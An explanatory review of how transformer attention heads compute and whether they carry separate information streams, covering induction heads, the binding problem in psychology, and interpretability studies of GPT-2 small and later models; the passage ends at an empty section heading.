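# Whether attention heads carry separate streams of information, and how far attention resembles binding in the brain

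## Attention heads, separate streams and the binding problem

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It treats a text as a row of positions and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. Researchers have asked whether each head carries a separate stream of information, which would let them describe the model head by head. They have also asked whether attention resembles binding, the process by which human perception and memory keep track of which features belong to which object. Both questions depend on what a head computes, and two formulas describe most of that computation.

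### What an attention head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. Most transformers alternate attention with feedforward blocks (also known as MLPs). The feedforward blocks work on one position at a time, so information about an earlier word can reach a later position only through an attention head.

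Each head has four learned matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At a destination position $i$, the head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ by the first matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. At every possible source position $j$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ in the standard way:

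$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum stops at position $i$ because the model cannot use later text. This operation, the softmax, makes every weight positive and the weights add up to one. For example, if three source positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

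The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream at the destination:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad v_j = W_O W_V x_j$$

The first formula sets where the head reads from, and the second sets what it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit (queries and keys) and the OV circuit (output and values). To show how separable the two circuits are, they describe running a model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second holds them fixed at the recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

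Textbook descriptions usually stack the results of a layer's heads side by side and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which makes it look as if each head had its own compartment. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h c_i^{h}$$

A later component therefore receives the sum of the contributions, with no label showing which head contributed which part, just as a total of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. The contributions can stay distinguishable only if they point in different directions within the vector, and the architecture does not require that.

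The residual stream has room for some heads to write into separate dimensions, but not for all of them to do so. A head typically writes into 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so any two heads can easily use separate dimensions. In the usual design, which Kadem and Zheng describe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the width of a head is the width of the stream divided by the number of heads in the layer, so the heads of a single layer can fill every dimension of the stream. If the heads in the next layer also use their full width, they have to write into the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected this space to be in high demand, and they saw hints that some heads and feedforward neurons clear it by writing the negative of what they read.

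### A worked example: the induction mechanism

The best understood computation in attention is continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's score (copying).

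Given the text "Harry Potter smiled. Then Harry", with each word treated as one token, a model with this mechanism will favour "Potter" as the next word. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer that does the equivalent with pairs of items and labels. It has two layers, with one head in each, and no feedforward blocks. On the Harry Potter text, the mechanism works as follows.

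1. At the start, the residual stream at "Potter" contains the identity of that token and its position. It contains nothing about Harry.
2. The head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "Potter" it puts most of its weight on "Harry" and adds a transformed copy of that vector. The position now holds two facts: this token is "Potter", and the token before it was "Harry".
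3. In the second layer, the head at the final "Harry" forms a query from the identity of its own token. The key at "Potter" comes from the fact that the previous token was "Harry". The two match, so "Potter" gets a large attention weight.
4. The second head adds a transformed copy of the vector at "Potter" to the final position. The output layer reads the token's identity from that copy and raises the score of "Potter".

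One layer is not enough, because "Potter" and the second "Harry" initially have no information in common. The first head has to create the overlap that the second head uses.

Muşat and colleagues could describe their trained model almost completely. It used only four subspaces (sets of directions) of the residual stream: one for the original tokens and positions, one for what the first head writes, one for what the second head copies from the original embeddings, and one for what the second head could copy of the first head's output. This looks like strong support for separate streams, although the theoretical part of the work used a modified transformer that places each head's output next to the existing vector instead of adding it. In that model, 3 of a possible 19 trainable quantities were enough to form the induction mechanism. Because the separation is built into the modified design,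 it cannot show that ordinary training would produce separate streams.

Heads that behave like induction heads also appear in much larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. However, heads that behave alike may work differently inside. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position information in the residual stream can use a second algorithm to produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence in large models.

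Even the smallest case weakens the idea that each head has one job, because completing the pattern takes two heads. The first head may also have other uses. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), models can learn previous-token heads for reasons such as joining word fragments. After publishing the original wiring diagram, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind it. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

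### Three meanings of "separate"

Claims that attention heads carry separate streams tend to conflate three ideas. The first is that each head has one function, and the second is that only one head performs each function. The third is that different kinds of information occupy orthogonal subspaces (subspaces at right angles to each other), so a component can read one kind without picking up the others.

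A small example shows that the third can be true when the first two are false. Suppose a residual stream has just two dimensions. The first stands for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and the second for shape (+1 for circle, −1 for square). Head A always writes 0.6 of the colour value and 0.3 of the shape value. Head B writes 0.4 of the colour and 0.7 of the shape. For a red square, this gives:

| | Colour direction | Shape direction |
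|---|---|---|
| Head A writes | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Head B writes | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Total in the residual stream | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Colour and shape are perfectly separate in the sum of the two heads' outputs, even though each head contributes to both. A researcher would therefore not find a "colour head", and looking only at the residual stream would not reveal the mixing.

Conversely, heads and functions can match one to one while the directions the heads write along overlap. If head A writes only colour, along (1, 0), and head B writes only shape, along (0.8, 0.6), a component that reads along (1, 0) gets 1.8 for a red circle and 0.2 for a red square, although both are red. Reading along (0.6, −0.8) instead cancels the shape and recovers the colour, but the colour signal is only 0.6 times as strong. Orthogonal directions make the two features easy to read separately, but they are not strictly necessary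 for this.

Experiments on single heads bear on the first two claims, and experiments on the geometry of the residual stream bear on the third. A result about one claim is weak evidence about the others.

### The binding problem

Separate directions for colour and shape do not preserve which colour belongs to which shape when the vectors for two objects are added together. In the two-dimensional example above, a red square is (1, −1) and a blue circle is (−1, 1), and they add up to (0, 0). A red circle and a blue square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also add up to (0, 0). Giving each of the four features its own dimension would not help, because both scenes contain red, blue, circle and square and would still have the same sum.

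*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which a list of features cannot distinguish from a green apple and a red pear. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. It is one part of the binding problem, which neuroscientists and psychologists studied in the brain long before machine learning researchers worked on it.

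A more exact statement comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They describe a scene by two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code $F$ records which features are present, and the object code $O$ records which combinations of features are present. Knowing the objects always fixes the features, but knowing the features may leave the objects open. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in a representation $Z$, beyond what the features explain, as

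$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the example with two equally likely scenes, the features are the same in both, so they reveal nothing about which scene it is. A representation that distinguishes the scenes holds exactly one bit of binding information.

The best known psychological account is feature integration theory. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and in parallel across the visual field, but can combine them into objects only later, by focusing attention on one location at a time. They called attention the "glue" that joins the features.

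In one of Treisman and Gelade's tests, six people searched cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, mostly brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition they looked for a green T, which a person can only identify by checking colour and shape together. In the other they looked for any blue letter or any S, which a person can identify by a single feature. Search times for the green T rose in a straight line as letters were added, consistent with a scan at about 60 milliseconds per item. When a blue letter or an S was present, each extra item added only about 3 milliseconds on average. Treisman and Gelade admitted that each experiment on its own might allow other interpretations, and they relied on the agreement between several different tests.

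Binding errors are more direct evidence. When people cannot focus attention on each object, they sometimes combine features from different objects, an error called an illusory conjunction. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes participants who reported a blue A or a red X when the display had combined the letters and colours differently. They made such errors more often than they reported a letter or colour that was absent, so guessing does not explain them. Patients with Balint's syndrome, a disorder that follows damage to the parietal lobes, have similar trouble outside the laboratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, Treisman says healthy people have the same problem "if we give them brief exposures and overload attention". Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, accepts that Treisman's theory has critical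 limitations but defends its core idea that spatial attention, location and binding work together.

Language raises the same problem. In "Mary gave the book to John", who does what matters more than the words. A role is a named position such as giver or receiver, and a filler is whatever occupies it. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes an early solution by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the tensor product, which represents each role and each filler by a vector. For each role-filler pair, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other to get a matrix, then adds up the matrices for all the pairs. If giver is (1, 0), receiver is (0, 1), Mary is (1, 0) and John is (0, 1), then "Mary gave to John" becomes a matrix with ones on the main diagonal, and "John gave to Mary" becomes one with ones on the other diagonal. Adding the vectors for Mary and John would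 have given (1, 1) for both sentences.

### Proposed solutions, and why attention invites comparison

The tensor product is a conjunctive code, in which some units respond to combinations of features. In the brain, these would be neurons that respond to red squares but not to red or to squares in general. *The Importance of Being Relevant* traces the idea to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The standard objection is that the number of combinations grows too quickly. Representing 20 colours, 20 shapes and 20 sizes takes 60 units if each feature has its own unit, but 8,000 if each combination does. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* cites calculations by Ghose and Maunsell, who concluded that the visual cortex has enough neurons that this is not a real problem.

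A binding tag avoids this problem. If "red" and "square" both carry one tag while "blue" and "circle" carry another, a system can find the shape that goes with red by looking for the matching tag. Synchrony uses timing as the tag, so the neurons for red and square fire together, out of step with those for blue and circle. This would let a few feature neurons represent many combinations. However, according to *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, the evidence that the brain uses synchrony for binding is "limited and controversial", whereas conjunctive coding is well established at most levels of visual processing. The most common kind of conjunctive coding joins a feature with a location.

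Location is also central to Treisman's solution. If the system processes one location at a time, the features it finds there belong together, and it does not need a separate code for every combination. This is slower, because objects are processed one after another. *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* adds that the attended region should be small, because a wide region may include features from several objects and cause more binding errors.

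Keys and queries resemble these proposals because a key can work as a tag. In the induction example, the key at "Potter" carries the mark "the token before was Harry", which the query at the second "Harry" matches. The tensor product has a closer, mathematical likeness to attention. To find out who fills a role, one multiplies the summed matrix by the vector $r$ for that role. The result is $\sum_j (r_j \cdot r) f_j$, a sum of all the fillers $f_j$, each weighted by how well its own role $r_j$ matches the cue $r$. With keys as the roles, values as the fillers and a query as the cue, this is the formula for an attention head without the softmax. If the role vectors are orthogonal, each filler also has its own subspace, so orthogonality can itself solve a binding problem when the subspaces correspond to roles.

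Attention also seems to address one of Greff and colleagues' criticisms of ordinary neural networks, which is that the weights that determine the flow of information are fixed at training time. A head's matrices are fixed then too, but the head computes new attention weights for each input.

Attention in transformers differs from attention in the brain in ways that the shared name tends to hide. Treisman's focused attention selects one location at a time, whereas a transformer's heads work in parallel and each spreads its weight over every position. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for each token from the start, so it does not face the full superposition catastrophe until information from several tokens is combined in one place. Attention can itself produce binding errors. Elhage and colleagues found that if a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep ... in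 mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise that of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit encodes which preposition goes with which noun. These errors look a lot like illusory conjunctions, but they come from how the head splits up its computation, not from overload.

### How researchers test what a head does

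Many early studies of attention heads plotted their attention weights. These maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but they do not show what a head causes. Kadem and Zheng's review of the debate describes experiments in which Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced learned attention patterns with very different ones and got the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes caused large failures.

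One reason for this is that the formula for the head's update multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 moves less than a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5. Because the weights must add up to one, a head has to attend somewhere even when it has no useful information to move, and Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small. Maps also leave out the other heads. The map of the induction head shows a strong link from "Harry" to "Potter", but not the first-layer head that made the link possible.

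Ablation tests a head by removing its output and measuring how much the model's performance on a task drops. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This can create activations that never occur in normal use, so some researchers use the output's average over a dataset instead. A large drop shows that the model, as it stands, depends on the head for that task. It does not show what the head contributes, because the drop might come from disturbing later components.

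A small loss is harder to interpret. In the colour and shape example, removing head A leaves 0.4 and −0.7, and removing head B instead leaves 0.6 and −0.3. A later component that only checks the signs would still output "red square" in either case. Each head therefore seems unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both erases the colour and the shape. Kadem and Zheng identify this redundancy as a basic difficulty for the method. Michel and colleagues (2019) tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little on their own. Those heads may do nothing, or others may cover for them.

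Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model, usually on a different input. Suppose one text contains "Harry Potter" and a second has "Harry Smith" in the same place, and both end in "Harry". A researcher can take the induction head's output from the second text and insert it while the model processes the first. If the model now predicts "Smith", that output carried the surname and was enough to change the answer. Patching reveals more than ablation about what information a component carries, but the conclusion applies only to the difference between those two texts, and the model may also have other ways to reach the same answer.

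*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* used a variant that moves activations between stages of training, inserting the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This suggests that some random heads already have a slight tendency towards induction once previous-token information is available. However, the increase is small, and 0.122 is far below the 0.98 that the strongest heads in Llama-3-8B reach.

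Path patching limits the intervention to a single route. In the induction example, a researcher could change what the first head contributes to the second head's keys without changing what it contributes to anything else. If the prediction then changes, that connection matters, which patching the head's whole output could not show. Elhage and colleagues used a related technique to test whether heads in a two-layer model pass on content that earlier heads have already moved. They held all attention weights fixed, replayed saved head outputs, and found that these chains made little difference to the model's performance. Researchers have to choose which routes to test, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head chains grows with the cube.

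Probing, by contrast, tests what information is present, by training a small separate model, the probe, to read a variable such as colour from the activations. Huang and colleagues prove that the probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the variable given the representation. Good performance on new data therefore shows that the information is there, but poor performance may only mean that the probe was too simple or poorly trained, which is why they compare several types. Their measure of binding beyond features needs more caution because it combines the losses of two probes. A weak object probe makes the estimate too low and a weak feature probe makes it too high, so the result is not a guaranteed minimum.

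A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In the two-dimensional example, a probe could read shape perfectly from the residual stream even if every later component used only colour. To find out whether the model uses shape, a researcher has to change the representation of shape in the residual stream and see whether the output changes.

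## What single heads do in GPT-2 small and later models

Much of what researchers know about individual heads comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one person can look at all 144 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

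### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" naturally continues with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. They measured success by the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

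Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, starting at the output and working backwards. They took each head's activation on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and inserted it along a single path.

1. They first patched the direct route from each head to the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer. At the final word, "to", these name mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
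2. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries, which set where those heads attend. Four heads stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). They attend from "to" back to the second "John", and their output steers the name movers away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.
3. The S-inhibition heads read values at the second "John", so the next step was to find which heads write there. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went".
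4. The induction heads find "went" because previous token heads have already marked it as the word that follows "John".

The table lists the classes roughly in the order in which they run.

| Class | Heads | Attends to | Writes at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | first "John" | "went" | marks that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | first "John" | second "John" | signals a repeated name and where it occurred |
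| Induction | 4 | "went" | second "John" | the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | second "John" | "to" | lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "Mary" | "to" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "Mary" | "to" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly the names | "to" | little, unless the name movers are missing |

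In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", whereas in ordinary induction that output would raise the score of "went". To find out what the pointer contains, Wang and colleagues altered the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position they signalled produced at least 88% of the reduction in score difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the name produced less than 8%.

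This comes close to a separate stream, since the signal contains position and almost no identity, but several heads carry it. One step later, the streams are together again. The output of the S-inhibition heads contains both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and Wang and colleagues found that the score difference is roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the wrong one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. They patched all four heads at once, so the formula does not show whether each head carries both signals or whether the heads divide them.

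Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the position signal mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues took the outputs of the two layers with induction heads from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. With new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, 93% of the score difference remained, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

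The circuit passes some demanding tests. Its 26 heads still produce 87% of the full model's score difference when every other head is replaced by its average output. If the model finds the answer by eliminating repeated names, repeating "Mary" should also make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

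The account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two score differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect. Wang and colleagues also did not study the feedforward blocks in detail, although removing all the blocks after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

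### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads supply most of the direct effect favouring "Mary". Other heads had changed their behaviour and compensated for the loss. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers".

Before the removal, four of these eight heads resembled weak name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Their shared label therefore covers several different behaviours, and it describes what the heads do after the removal better than what they do in the intact model.

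This makes it hard to assign the function "copy the right name" to particular heads. In the intact model three heads do most of the copying, but at least eight others can contribute. Someone who looked only at the 5% loss would conclude that the name movers were almost useless. A head's role also depends on what earlier heads have done, so listing functions by studying each head separately would miss the backups.

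Wang and colleagues suspected, without testing it, that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that can cope with missing parts.

### Copy suppression, a head with one main job

Head 10.7, one of the two negative heads in the circuit, lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict when that word has already appeared in the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this usually helps the model on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the head lowers the score of the right answer because that answer is a name that has already appeared.

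The head's weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues tested every token in the model's vocabulary and found that, for 84.7% of them, attending to the token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores fall most. To test the QK side, they built a query from the prediction of each token and compared it with every token's key. The predicted token's key was the best match in 95.7% of cases.

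They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the description covers. They deleted everything except copy suppression: at each position they kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from those only the part of the head's output that lowers the token's own score. They compared this stripped-down head with one replaced by its average output:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

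Each $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9%, meaning that the stripped-down head causes 23.1% of the divergence that removing the head would cause. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the result rises to 88.1%.

This is the strongest evidence for a single function in any of GPT-2 small's heads, because it covers ordinary text and measures how much the description leaves out. It supports the claim that the head has one main job, but the remaining 23.1% may include other behaviour. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain how strongly the head will act in a given context. Their test uses the head's actual attention weights for the tokens it keeps, rather than predicting them. It measures only the head's direct effect on the output, although they found that most of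 the head's effect on the model's error is direct.

Copy suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers lowers the score difference by less than they contribute. For example, if the name movers add 3 to the score difference and the negative heads subtract 1, the total is 2. Without the name movers, "Mary" is no longer strongly predicted, so the negative heads have nothing to suppress and subtract nothing. The total falls to 0 rather than −1. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of this recovery by comparing its contribution before and after the removal. The two negative heads accounted for 39%, and other heads accounted for the rest by starting to copy the name themselves. Dropout does not fully explain the recovery either, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without it.

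### An inspection of all 144 heads

Heads that researchers choose because they look interesting may not be typical, so Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They judged about 80% of a random sample of features to be interpretable, with meanings such as "the token 'board' comes next by induction" or "the current sentence is a question".

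They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads laid side by side. Each feature direction $d_i$ can therefore be cut into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice shows how much of the feature comes from that head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For every head, Robert Krzyzanowski looked at the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they were related. He judged all ten to be related in 14 heads, while the other 130 (90.3%) had at least one feature unrelated to the rest. This is the source of the widely repeated claim that over 90% of attention heads are polysemantic, meaning they perform several unrelated functions. The paper gives the figure as "at least 90%" in its abstract and "about 90%" in the main text.

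The figure counts heads in one small model, based on one person's judgement of ten features per head. It does not measure how often a head performs each function or how much the model depends on it. A head with nine related features and one stray feature counts as polysemantic, just like a head with ten unrelated ones. Of the 130 heads, eight had only one or two exceptions, and another four had features in exactly two categories. The count could be too low, because a head may have other functions outside its top ten features, or too high, because the features may share a theme that nobody noticed.

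Whether a head counts as having one function or many can depend on how broadly its behavior is described. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and raise the scores of words related to it. The head was classified as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but it could also be described as having one function, raising the scores of words that fit the topic. Copy suppression is a similarly broad description of what head 10.7 does, since it covers almost every word in the vocabulary. Counting the suppression of each word separately would give that head thousands of functions.

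Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder. This head seemed to copy digits that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads of that layer one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. Wang and colleagues had listed the same head as a backup name mover. Its work on digits and names could loosely count as copying, but completing the random-looking ends of web addresses is hard to fit under that label.

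The inspection also shows that a head's label from one task may not always apply elsewhere. All ten top features of head 4.11, a previous token head in the indirect-object circuit, showed previous-token behaviour, and all ten of head 6.9's showed induction. But for head 7.9, an S-inhibition head in the circuit, eight of the ten concerned reasoning and justification, with attention to words such as "believe" and "clearly". Steering attention away from a repeated name may be a small part of what that head does.

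Heads that look redundant can also do different things. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 responds when a single token repeats, while head 5.1 mostly requires a match of two or more tokens. They took real texts with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens, leaving a match of one. Head 5.1's average attention to the token an induction head should attend to fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. Researchers relying on an ablation study might mistake the two heads for copies of each other.

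### Heads with several jobs in other models

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that take a word or number in an ordered sequence and produce the next one, such as "Tuesday" from "Monday". Gould and colleagues found these heads in language models of different designs and sizes. Part of the mechanism is also shared across models. The heads use features that depend on a number's remainder after division by 10, so 7, 17 and 27 share a feature. Despite having such a clear function, the heads also perform other tasks, so Gould and colleagues call them polysemantic.

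A more direct test comes from head 1.4 of a small attention-only model with four layers. The head acts as an induction head in some places and attends to the last few tokens in others. In computer code, it also attends from a line break to an earlier line with deeper indentation. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text, at just the position where a behaviour mattered, cut the model's correct top predictions from 93% to 25% on induction prompts, from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on prompts testing attention to recent tokens. So the model uses all three behaviours, although what the head does in many other places did not fit a simple category.

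*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) examined several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Earlier work had found that one of them helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the head also attended between the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The year behaviour was strong only for years from 1000 to 1986.

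A second head was already known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it also helps with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The features involved differ across the three cases and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one function, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test.

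A third head, which fits neither label, tends to attend to whatever does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. Reliable behaviour on purpose-built sentences can therefore be only part of what a head does.

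Luger and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a single neuron in a feedforward block writes along one direction, so later components need information from other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head writes into many dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small) and can put unrelated results in different directions, so a head with three functions could carry three separate streams. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head works this way.

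### What pruning shows

Research on removing heads began before most of this work on their functions. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used a method that learns which heads to switch off in translation models. They removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, of an English–Russian model. The translation score fell by only 0.15 BLEU, on a scale that runs to 100. The heads with recognisable linguistic roles were the last to be removed. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), from the same month, also reported that many heads could be removed from BERT with little loss.

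These results imply that the remaining heads are enough for the test in question, not that the removed heads did nothing. Other heads may compensate for their removal, as the backups do for the name movers. A removed head may also matter only for rare kinds of text, which barely affect an average score. A head that is kept may still have several functions, since removing such a head would also hurt performance.

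Later theory suggests why specialised and removable heads occur together. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies a task in which a model must represent many relations between items. Performance on this task depends mainly on the total size of the keys across all heads. Splitting that total among more heads reduces interference between relations, until each head becomes too narrow to represent a relation properly.

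The softmax may also make heads look less specialised than they could be, because it forces idle heads to attend to something, which adds noise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified task in which only one position in the sequence matters, and compares the standard softmax with variants designed to reduce this noise. With two of these variants, the model needed roughly one head per hidden feature and could lose the rest without much harm. With eight heads and three features, for instance, about five would be removable. One head per stream nearly holds here, but the task is far simpler than language and the result depends on replacing the standard softmax.

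### Heads scored for concepts

Another approach is to choose a concept and find the heads that write about it. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) did this in Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. The model has an output direction for every token, and adding that direction to the final residual stream raises the token's score. Basile and colleagues approximated each head's output as a combination of a few of these directions. On trivia questions, one head's top directions were those for "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head's were mostly for digits, and a third's were for nationalities.

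They scored a head for a concept by calculating how much of the variation in its output could be explained using only the directions of related words, such as the names of countries. They then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads' output. If a head normally adds $c$ to the residual stream, reversing its output changes the total by $2c$, twice as much as removing it (ablation).

Reversing 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions declined more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Basile and colleagues also scored heads for offensive words and measured how many toxic responses the model gave to two sets of prompts. The table gives this number as a proportion of the original.

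| Heads reversed | Web prompts, chosen heads | Web prompts, random heads | Engineered prompts, chosen heads | Engineered prompts, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Some concepts are therefore concentrated in a small share of the heads, but the separation is incomplete. Reversing 32 heads still left between half and two thirds of the toxic responses, and the country heads also contributed to other answers. The score measures how well one concept explains a head's output on one set of texts, so it cannot rule out other functions on other texts. It also favours heads that write directly towards output words. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly affect later heads, and a dictionary of output words could easily miss a signal like "the repeated name came after 'and'".

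### Whether the same heads return after retraining

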